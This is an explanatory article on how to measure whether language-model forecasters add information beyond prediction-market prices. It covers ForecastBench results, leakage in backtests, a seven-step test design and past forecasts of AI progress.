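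On real data, the gain needs a correction because an extra coefficient always improves the fit at least slightly, even if the "forecasts" are random numbers. In large samples, twice the total gain from a useless forecast follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. With N questions, the average gain per question from a useless forecast is therefore 1/(2N), and the evaluator subtracts this amount. The correction is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.018 nats for 28.

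The measure can still credit a forecaster who knows only how traders err. In the earlier example, political and weather contracts all cost 20 cents, but the political ones pay out 7% of the time and the weather ones 28%. A forecaster who knows only how traders err on each subject would gain 0.04 nats, more than half as much as B. Fitting the price model separately for each subject prevents this but requires many more questions.

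### Useful alone or useful together

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares forecasts by how useful they are to people making decisions. It considers every possible decision, from cheap precautions against unlikely events to expensive bets on likely ones, and scales the stakes so that the decisions are comparable. The "informativeness gap" of one forecast over another is its largest advantage in any of these decisions. Two forecasts can each have a gap over the other, because one may be better for cheap precautions and the other for expensive bets.

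Measuring each forecaster's largest advantage over the other can separate forecasters that have nearly the same score. When Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite whether the price of Bitcoin would rise by at least $100, the models' Brier scores were 0.283 and 0.284. But Gemini's largest advantage over GPT-4o mini was 0.118, while GPT-4o mini's largest advantage over Gemini was 0.042. Both models were poor forecasters on this question, since they would have scored better by always forecasting 50%.

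The informativeness gap is useful for choosing one forecast, but it doesn't show what a second forecast would add. Suppose the event is that two coin tosses both come up heads. The market price reflects only the first toss, and a forecaster knows only the second. Each gives a probability of 0% half the time and 50% otherwise, and they are equally accurate, so neither is better for any decision. Together they determine the outcome, and the log-likelihood gain over the price alone is 0.35 nats. A also gets credit under this measure, because acting on A's forecasts leads to better decisions than acting on the uncorrected price.

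*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a measure that is closer to added information. It measures how much decisions could improve if a new signal were combined with the information already reflected in someone's decisions.

### Two years of models on ForecastBench

The Vaticinus study applied the log-likelihood gain to 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026. It covered 342 combinations of model and prompt, which made 370,972 forecasts on settled market questions. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 families. The table gives the average gains in nats per forecast.

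| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, 25 rounds | 0.0046 | 0.0012 |
| 23 superforecasters, one round | 0.109 | 0.091 |
| Median of the superforecasters, one round | 0.126 | 0.117 |

About three quarters of the models' apparent gain came from small-sample bias. Correcting for this bias barely changed the superforecasters' gain, although their correction was larger because each answered only about 28 questions.

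The models' gain didn't rise over time, with an estimated trend of −0.004 nats a year (95% interval −0.008 to −0.002). Models released by the middle of 2024 averaged 0.0014 nats, and those released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. The regression can always ignore a useless forecast, so the negative average doesn't mean that newer models have negative information. The number of settled questions per round fell from about 250 to between 40 and 100, so the recent averages are noisier and depend more on the correction.

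Vaticinus sells a forecasting engine that it says "predicts like an expert human forecaster", and it advertises the study on its website. This gives it a commercial interest in finding that human experts help and bigger models don't. However, the forecasts are public and the company released its code, so anyone can check the calculations.

The researchers also tested whether these measures can rank individual forecasters. They repeatedly split the questions into random halves, ranked the models on each half and correlated the two rankings, so a correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The average correlation was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.22 for the coefficient c and 0.09 for the log-likelihood gain. A leaderboard sorted by log-likelihood gain would therefore be close to random. The gain is more informative when averaged over many models, because some of the noise cancels.

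Similarity to the price explains only part of the coefficient's unreliability. The study's figures imply that a typical model's log odds correlated at about 0.5 or 0.6 with the market's, which makes the standard error of c only about 15–25% larger. The main problem is probably that most models added very little information to the price, so the differences between their coefficients were mostly luck.

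Measuring the gain helps interpret a change in c. In 17 families of models, showing the models the price improved the Brier score by a median of 0.033 and lowered c by a median of 0.19. The average log-likelihood gain was close to zero both without the price (0.0008) and with it (0.0028), so the models had almost no added information to lose. Without the gain, the drop in c might be mistaken for a sign that they had stopped using their own information.

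### Weak points in the comparison with superforecasters

The contrast with the superforecasters depends on one round and 56 market questions. When the researchers compared both groups on only those questions, the superforecasters' gain was 0.084 nats and the models' was −0.003, so the humans' advantage was not due to easier questions. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true advantage could be tiny or twice the estimate. The study's claim that the superforecasters added about 75 times as much as the models is therefore very uncertain, and the researchers describe it as the result of a single round.

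The market also did unusually badly on those questions, with a Brier score of 0.131 compared with 0.069 on all the market questions in the round. In another round, the superforecasters might have fewer market mistakes to correct.

The superforecasters may also have had newer information than the price. They had nine days to forecast, and the study's reference price appears to be the one recorded before they started. In the study, the superforecaster median beat the market by 0.044 Brier points. Dominus, who used the price on the day forecasts were due, found a lead of 0.017 on nearly the same number of questions. If the age of the price explains the difference, more than half of the lead came from news or newer prices during those nine days. A person who only looked up the latest price would also have shown a log-likelihood gain.

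The correction of 1/(2N) is an approximation for large samples. With 28 questions, most of them priced near 0% or 100%, a regression can fit a few surprising outcomes by luck and produce a gain much larger than 1/(2N). For the models, the researchers checked the correction by fitting the regressions on half of the questions and scoring them on the other half. The gain for July 2024 was −0.001 nats, also close to zero. The superforecasters had answered too few questions for the same check. A single regression on all their forecasts gave a gain of 0.08 before correction, which suggests that overfitting to individuals isn't the whole explanation, but this regression uses the same 56 outcomes.

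The result for the models is based on more data, but the 370,972 forecasts are not all independent. On average, about 50 of them answer the same question and so depend on the same outcome. Some models could also have added information even though the average gain was near zero. The highest gain across all rounds was 0.013 nats, for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. That gain could be real, but the highest of many noisy estimates is usually due partly to luck.

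Finally, every question had a crowd price, so the study doesn't show how much a model would help on questions without one. The study calls these prices liquid, but the term fits poorly for Manifold, where people bet play money, and Metaculus, where nobody trades.

### When a model and the market together beat the market

Alur and colleagues found that their AIA Forecaster added information to market prices. They took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that settled in April and May 2025, and asked about each on five dates, making 1,610 questions. They then looked for the weighted average of forecast and price with the lowest Brier score, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

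| | Brier score | Weight in the best average |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Market price | 0.111 | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
| Weighted average | 0.106 | |

They left out one question at a time so that the average was not judged on the data used to choose its weights. Overfitting is a minor concern because there is only one weight to choose. A bigger concern is that the five questions about a market usually share an outcome, so the test has closer to 322 independent results than 1,610.

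For small improvements, the gain in nats is roughly the improvement in Brier score divided by 2p(1 − p). Here p(1 − p) averages about 0.11, so the improvement of 0.005 corresponds to about 0.02 nats. That is well over ten times the figure for models on ForecastBench and roughly a quarter of the figure for superforecasters.

However, the comparison used the price without recalibrating it, and the weights had to add up to 1. As with forecaster A, recalibration can look like information in this kind of regression. For example, suppose events priced at 20% happen 15% of the time and events priced at 80% happen 85% of the time. Someone who rounds every price to 0% or 100% gets a Brier score of 0.15, worse than the market's 0.13. But averaging the two, with a 25% weight on the rounded forecasts, gives probabilities of 15% and 85% and a score of 0.1275. The rounded forecasts would seem to add information,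 even though the person who made them knows nothing about the events. The AIA Forecaster's last step also pushes its probabilities away from 50% by a fixed formula, so some of its contribution could come from recalibration.

The same doubt applies to an older result from election forecasting. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) compared state-by-state market prices with the probabilities from a statistical model. On the day before the election, the market's Brier score was 0.141, the model's was 0.134 and their simple average scored 0.123. The market did poorly in several states because it correctly favoured the Democrat but with too little confidence. Recalibrating the prices might have captured some of the improvement without the model.

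Other combinations have had mixed results. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that mixing a language model's forecast with the price helped in "mention markets", where people bet on whether somebody will say a particular word. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the market had a Brier score of 0.176 and the average of four models scored 0.219. A blend of the two scored 0.189 with half the weight on the models and 0.179 with a fifth. Because a blend's Brier score is a quadratic function of the weight, these figures imply that even a very small weight on the models would have made the blend less accurate than the price alone.

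### Why some models beat prices when most add nothing

Access to news probably explains much of the difference. Most of the models in the Vaticinus study answered from memory or with a few supplied articles, while traders could read that morning's news. Alur and colleagues tested the effect of searching on markets that were still open in August 2025, and blocked their system's access to the main prediction markets. On the 64 markets that closed within about a week and a half, the system scored 0.100 with a search tool and 0.361 without one, which is much worse than always saying 50%. The market scored 0.111, but with so few questions, that is too close to 0.100 to tell which was better.

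Systems with research tools also did slightly better in the Vaticinus data. Outside teams entered them in 13 of the rounds, and their average gain after correction was 0.0040 nats, compared with 0.0012 for the other models. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the systems' average gain fell to roughly zero without their best round. The study proposes only as a hypothesis that research adds information and scale doesn't. The effects of research and scale are also hard to separate, because a more capable model may be better at research.

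How much a forecaster can add to the price also depends on the market and on how soon the event will be settled. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that the corrections from language models were smaller on questions with more participants, as one would expect if larger crowds miss less. Alur and colleagues included any market that had been open for a week and had traded at least 5,000 contracts, which is little trading when a contract pays $1. On the Prophet Arena benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the Kalshi price long before an event was settled, but less accurate in the final hours.

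In studies that test forecasters on past events, gains may also come from search results that leak information from after the forecast date, which the price couldn't reflect. Even a little leakage could matter when the whole improvement is 0.005. Leakage can't explain results from live tests, such as the small leads of five models over Kalshi and Polymarket prices in Gu and colleagues' data, if the models did forecast in advance. But those five were the best of 18, while the near-zero figure from ForecastBench is an average over hundreds of models and prompts.

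A model can also beat the price without adding any information. On Prophet Arena, GPT-5 was given the market price and beat its Brier score by only 0.003. Yang and colleagues also report that GPT-5's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the market. If every group of forecasts were off by exactly the average, calibration error would add 0.042² = 0.0018 to GPT-5's Brier score and 0.069² = 0.0048 to the market's. The difference is 0.003, the same as GPT-5's lead. This calculation is rough because the real errors vary between groups, but GPT-5 may have beaten Kalshi in the same way as forecaster A. Fitting the price-only model to those questions and then adding GPT-5's forecasts would show whether the forecasts add information to the price.

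## A fair test for language-model forecasters

Much of the doubt about these results comes from how evaluators collected the forecasts, and later analysis can't remove that doubt. Evaluators can avoid most of the problems by planning a test in advance and following seven steps, each of which takes time, takes money or leaves fewer questions to use.

### Step 1: ask before the event

The safest test is to collect forecasts of future events and wait for the outcomes. Many researchers instead run a backtest, in which they give a model a past date and ask it to forecast events whose outcomes are now known. They can score the forecasts the same day, but they risk leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model. This can happen through the choice of questions, the search tool or the training data.

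Paleka and colleagues use a time traveller to explain how the choice of questions can leak answers. If a visitor from 2035 already knows whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and asks us to guess, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet be sure of a no. Similarly, a model asked in a 2025 backtest whether Queen Elizabeth lived to 100 could work out that she didn't, because she would only have reached that age in 2026. A model could have used this reasoning to deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another.

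Other researchers wrote their questions after the events, using news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes/no questions in that set.

Search engines let users exclude pages published after a certain date, but the filters are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 393 Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% it returned a page that directly revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would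 launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a "related articles" box about a launch in December 2023.

The researchers then took 93 questions for which Google search results had revealed the answer and gave the pages from those results to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only the clean pages and 0.108 with the strongly leaking ones. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions with bad leaks.

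Better filters greatly reduce leaks. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked. Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used four layers of protection and found later information in 1.5% of the results that remained. But a forecasting system may read dozens of pages for each question, and if it reads 50, each with an independent 1.5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 53%. Even clean pages can be a problem, because today's search engine selects them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous worldwide only after the pandemic began.

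Training data is harder to check. GPT-4o normally gave October 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues told it the cutoff was November, it correctly gave November 15 as the date Biden met Xi, although it might have guessed this from earlier reports of a possible visit. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something.

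Evaluators often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can signal leakage that isn't there and can also miss real leakage. They tested five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to the crowd, on the earlier of these questions. Models know more about the world as it was near their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because an evaluator can't observe how the model would have done on the pre-cutoff questions without it.

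Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score. Suppose an event happens, and without any memory of it the model would have forecast 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36. If the memory moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the score drops to 0.09, which cuts the error by three quarters.

Asking for forecasts before the event prevents all of this, but it is slow, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time enough questions are settled. Short-term questions reduce the wait but are little help in judging how well a model forecasts events a year away. Developers can reasonably use backtests to choose between versions of a system. Zhang and Stadie suggest ways to estimate the leakage, such as comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier training cutoff.

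### Step 2: give everyone the same questions

Kevin Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in scores. If the other 38% is independent between forecasters, a comparison on separate sets of questions needs about 2.6 times as many questions to be as precise as one on a shared set.

Evaluators also need a rule for missing answers. Kevin Murphy's system keeps a running summary of its evidence and current probability, and early tests suggested that this greatly improved the forecasts of the model Kimi K2.5. But the model submitted 82.4% of its market forecasts with the summary and only 6.2% without it, and Murphy counted each failure as a forecast of 50%. He left the results out because much of the gain could have come simply from submitting an answer. Evaluators should rerun failed attempts where possible and report how many there were.

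The test should include some questions that no market has priced, such as whether a particular hospital will run short of an antibiotic. A test made up of market questions favours systems that are good at using prices and covers whatever traders like to bet on. ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market price, but they come from a few templates. In an early count that Paleka and colleagues cite, 3,220 of the benchmark's 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts.

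Unpriced questions take more work because someone has to write them, ideally with the people who need the answers, and then settle them. Both steps can introduce mistakes. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool settled questions automatically. The evaluator should publish each question's wording and the source that will be used to settle it before anyone forecasts.

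### Step 3: run each system with and without the price

A system that sees the market price can get a good score by copying it. Alur and colleagues ran their system both ways, with and without a search tool, on the ForecastBench questions that came from markets:

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Price hidden | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096, so the model made the price worse when it scored 0.103. Someone who saw only the 0.103 might have thought the model was nearly as good as the market. The results in the right-hand column look much more impressive, but this was a backtest with only 76 questions, so leakage and luck could account for part of them.

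Removing the price from the prompt isn't enough if the system can search. Even if the evaluator blocks the prediction markets' websites, as Alur and colleagues did in their tests, the system can find betting odds in news articles. The evaluator should therefore save every page the system retrieves and check whether excluding the questions for which it found a price changes the results. A model may also have seen human forecasts in training. For example, people have been betting on Manifold since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons.

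The saved pages also help explain mistakes. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models with and without news snippets. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without the news, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme and said yes. With the news, it read about the Mid-America Trucking Show and said no. News tended to help on finance and hurt on entertainment, but each subject had only 25 questions, so the pattern may not hold.

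This step doubles the number of runs. It also requires outside teams to share their logs or let the evaluator run their systems, and companies that want to keep their methods secret may refuse.

### Is hiding the price artificial?

Human forecasters can look at the market price, so Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models past market data openly and measuring how much they improve on the crowd's forecast. On this view, a test that hides the price rewards systems for doing well at a task no forecaster faces in practice.

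The objection is right about users who have a price. But other people use forecasts too, and they need different numbers:

| User | Most useful number |
|---|---|
| A company that wants the best single forecast of an event with a market | Score with the price shown, compared with the recalibrated price |
| A trader who already has the price and is thinking of buying forecasts | Added information |
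| A hospital with a question that no market covers | Score on unpriced questions |
| A researcher studying whether models are improving | Score with the price hidden |

Hiding the price of a market question only roughly reproduces the hospital's problem, because markets tend to cover events that newspapers also cover. A model can find far more about those events than about one hospital's stock of antibiotics. If an evaluator can obtain enough questions that have no market price, results on them should count for more than results on market questions with the price hidden.

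### Step 4: compare with four references

Different reference forecasts rule out different explanations for a good score:

- A forecaster who beats the base rate can tell some events from others.
- One who beats the raw price is more accurate than the market, but may have done it by correcting the traders' bias, like forecaster A.
- One who beats the recalibrated price probably knows something that the traders don't.
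- One who beats a simple statistical model can do more than extend past trends.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared models only with the base rate. It asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, with no search tool or information beyond the question. On the roughly 1,500 later questions, always forecasting the overall frequency of Yes would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement of 11–15%. Of two smaller Qwen models, one scored 0.210, too close to the base rate's score to distinguish the two, and the other did worse at 0.234.

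So the Claude models had some ability to tell which events were likely. However, the study used one base rate for nine subjects, from weather to cryptocurrency. If Yes outcomes are more common in some subjects than others, a model could beat the overall rate just by recognising the subject. Scoring each subject against its own base rate would rule this out.

The later questions, which were settled after June 2025, were also open to leakage. The training data of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran until January 2026, and about 480 of its 1,152 later questions were settled before then. Every question came from a market, but the study didn't compare the models with the market prices, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Its conclusion that leading models "barely beat" the base rate applies to models from 2024 and 2025 working from memory, and is little evidence of how well a current system with a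 search tool would do.

Kevin Murphy used a tougher reference that needs no language model. It copies the market price on market questions and gives the base rate for that type of question on the others. On 400 ForecastBench questions, this reference had a Brier Index of 69.9, and his own system scored 73.3. His was the only one of four AI systems to beat the reference by a statistically significant margin overall. On the market questions alone, even his system's lead over the price was not statistically significant.

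A model's forecast should be compared with the market price at the time of the forecast. For models without search, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) instead uses the price on the day each model's training data ended. This fairly tests what a model did with its knowledge, but a user choosing between the model and the market today needs today's price.

To recalibrate the price, the evaluator should use earlier questions on the same subjects and fix the formula before the test begins. Fitting it to the test questions would use outcomes that nobody knew at the time. Traders' biases change, so last year's correction may make this year's prices less accurate, and the evaluator should therefore report the raw price as well. Comparing a forecaster with four references also gives it four chances to look good by luck, so the evaluator should say in advance which comparison matters most.

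### Step 5: report the parts of the score separately

Li and colleagues also split the Brier score of their Claude Opus forecasts:

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Later questions | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The model's Brier score was better on the later questions because they were easier and the model was better calibrated on them. The Brier score alone doesn't show that the model's resolution, which is how well its forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, was worse on those questions.

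Reporting calibration alone is also misleading. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster has a calibration error of 0.0005 but a resolution of 0.0019, so their Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099).

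The split can also show what a weaker forecaster lacks. In late 2024, Metaculus found that its best bot and its Pros were both well calibrated, but that the Pros were more accurate because they were better at telling which events would happen. So recalibrating the bot would have done little to close the gap.

Neither calibration error nor resolution shows whether a forecaster has information that the market price lacks, so the evaluator should also report the log-likelihood gain over the recalibrated price. Estimating all three measures takes more data than estimating a plain score. With fewer than a few hundred questions, it may be better to report them only for groups of similar systems.

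### Step 6: treat related questions as one cluster

When several questions depend on the same election, treating them as independent makes the margin of error too small. An evaluator can avoid this by grouping related questions into clusters before the test and resampling whole clusters to calculate the margin of error.

Researchers don't always account for related outcomes and questions. Kevin Murphy's 200 dataset questions produced 591 outcomes, because he scored many of them at several dates, such as 7, 30 and 90 days ahead. He resampled whole questions when he tested parts of his own system, but individual outcomes when he compared it with the reference that needs no language model, so the evidence for his system's lead is probably weaker than it looks. Metaculus gave related questions lower weights only in the bot tournament, and weighted all questions equally in the spring match between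 bots and Pros.

Testing more models doesn't fix a shortage of independent questions either. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of different models on the later questions had an average correlation of 0.62, and 0.75 among the Claude models. If one of these models misjudges an event, the others usually do too.

### How many questions are enough?

The spring FutureEval match shows how large a test needs to be. The bots' average head-to-head score against the Pros was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions. Half the width of that interval is 3.62, which is about 1.98 standard errors, so

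standard error = 3.62 / 1.98 ≈ 1.82

standard deviation = 1.82 × √99 ≈ 18

On a typical question, then, the difference between the teams was many times larger than the average difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference D at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs

number of questions = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / D)²

| True difference | Bots' probability when the Pros say 80% | Questions needed |
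|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 76% | about 100 |
| 2.5 points | 78% | about 410 |
| 1.25 points | 79% | about 1,650 |

With 99 questions, Metaculus had only about a 10% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.25 points. At three seasons a year, it would need five to six years to collect 1,650 questions. If questions come in groups of five and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many, or about 3,000.

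The standard deviation also depends on how much the two teams disagree. For the second quarter of 2025, when the bots were far behind, the same calculation gives about 42 instead of 18. With that much disagreement, a test would need almost 9,000 questions to detect a difference of 1.25 points.

Testing a claim that bots and humans are equally good needs a different calculation. If the two teams really are equal, about 450 questions would give an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2.5 points of each other. This is much more practical than detecting a one-point difference, and for many users the difference between 78% and 80% wouldn't matter.

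In a small test, a worse forecaster can easily score higher than a better one. In an example from *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24% of tournaments with 50 questions.

### Step 7: publish every entry

The obvious way to stop a team from advertising only its luckiest system is to limit each team to one entry. In its contests for people, Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters more than once. Its bot tournament allows one prize-eligible bot per user, according to Metaculus's *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, but two bots with Preseen's name still finished in the top five.

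A better rule would let teams enter several systems but require them to register each one under the team's name before the first question. The evaluator would then publish all of a team's results together, including those of systems it withdrew. ForecastBench does part of this. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, say that the institute publishes each set of forecasts a day after submission. But some entries are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many systems a team has tried.

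Companies may stay away if they have to publish their failures. Other entrants could also copy published forecasts, so the evaluator should release them only after the question has closed.

### Humans and machines on equal terms

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch proposes a contest in which AI systems and superforecasters get the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules. He works for Good Judgment, but these terms are reasonable. He says no leading AI company has accepted the invitation. He also points out that Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, so a bot that matches one group hasn't necessarily matched the other.

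A fair test would score the forecasts that humans and AI systems have in place at the same moment, and remind the humans shortly beforehand to check theirs. In FutureEval, Pros had three days and bots had the last 90 minutes, so a bot could use news that came out after a Pro had last looked at the question. The deadline matters more than the number of hours each side gets, which should differ because a person may need a day to read what an AI system can read in minutes.

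Both sides should also have the same chance to update. Metaculus doesn't require bots to revise their forecasts in FutureEval, but it does in another tournament, Market Pulse. A test with a single deadline favours whoever is best at quick assessments. One that scores forecasts every day for three months also rewards keeping up with the news, and an AI system that checks it every hour would have a large advantage over a person with a job. That advantage is useful to clients, but the evaluator should report it separately from accuracy on the first day.

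Teamwork and averaging are harder to match. The Pros could discuss each question, while the bots worked alone until Metaculus combined their forecasts. But a single bot often combines several forecasts of its own. Metaculus's bots, for example, forecast each question five times and submit a combined answer. An evaluator could compare one person with one system, and then ten people who talk to each other with ten systems that can read one another's reasoning. Reporting what each side cost would also help, because a company might prefer a slightly worse forecast for $2 to a better one for $2,000.

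Finally, the human forecasters may be using AI. Metaculus lets people use AI tools in its human contests as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions, but it bans human involvement in its tournament bots' forecasts. If the humans win under such rules, it could mean that people forecast better than AI, or only that people using AI forecast better than AI alone. To find out, the evaluator would need to compare people who have AI tools with people who don't, and it would be hard to keep the second group from using AI outside a supervised room.

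A client who already buys an AI system's forecasts may care more about whether superforecasters would add anything than about who wins. The evaluator can measure this with the same log-likelihood gain, using the AI's forecast in place of the market price.

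## What past forecasts of AI progress show

Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions. Their record on AI progress is much worse, and they and many others have underestimated it. A few forecasters look good because they expected faster progress than everyone else. They may have understood AI better, or they may only have noticed that others were underestimating progress, much as forecaster A noticed that traders overpay for longshots.

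It helps to check whether a forecaster also knew which abilities would come first, because someone who shifts every date by the same amount can get the speed right without knowing anything about the order.

### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

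| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as yes/no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

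The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but they also expected more progress in climate technology, where they did worse. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI experts and the climate experts were probably different people. Still, a group that expected every technology to advance quickly would also have beaten the superforecasters on AI and lost to them on hydrogen.

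Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the medians still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

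The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risk of human extinction, so the scores don't help us decide whose long-term worries about AI to trust. We also can't learn much from the scores about whether anyone knew the order of events, because all four AI achievements happened and both groups had considered Olympiad gold the least likely.

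### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the research group Epoch AI reviewed. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast how well AI would do on a set of benchmarks by the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the best scores on two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
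|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was also close, at 1.1 against an actual score of 1.13. Some forecasters guessed too low on Cybench because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

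These forecasters were not typical. Most came through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which organised the survey, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but was no more accurate, because the crowd's median was already about right.

Whether the crowd correctly predicted which benchmarks would improve most depends on whether gains are measured from the scores before or after o3. Using the scores before o3, the median forecaster expected the largest gain on FrontierMath and the smallest on Cybench, but OSWorld gained most and Cybench came second. The rank correlation between expected and actual gains is zero. Using the scores after o3, OSWorld and Cybench have the two largest gains, both expected and actual, and the correlation is 0.8. But a random ordering of four benchmarks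 would do at least that well one time in six.

The survey's biggest miss was its median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which turned out to be $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster was predicting 3.4-fold growth, the same growth from the real starting figure would have given $22 billion, so the outdated figure would explain a large part of the error, but not all of it. Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

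Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third of the 421. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath but underestimated revenue, which she forecast at $17 billion. Raising all her forecasts would therefore have improved her revenue forecast but made most of her benchmark forecasts worse.

### Were forecasts generally too slow?

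Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress. Much of his evidence comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make monthly forecasts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel himself and includes his own mistakes.

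| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

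Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. Going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts then improved. Both corrections are general rules about the speed of progress, and they apply to many benchmarks.

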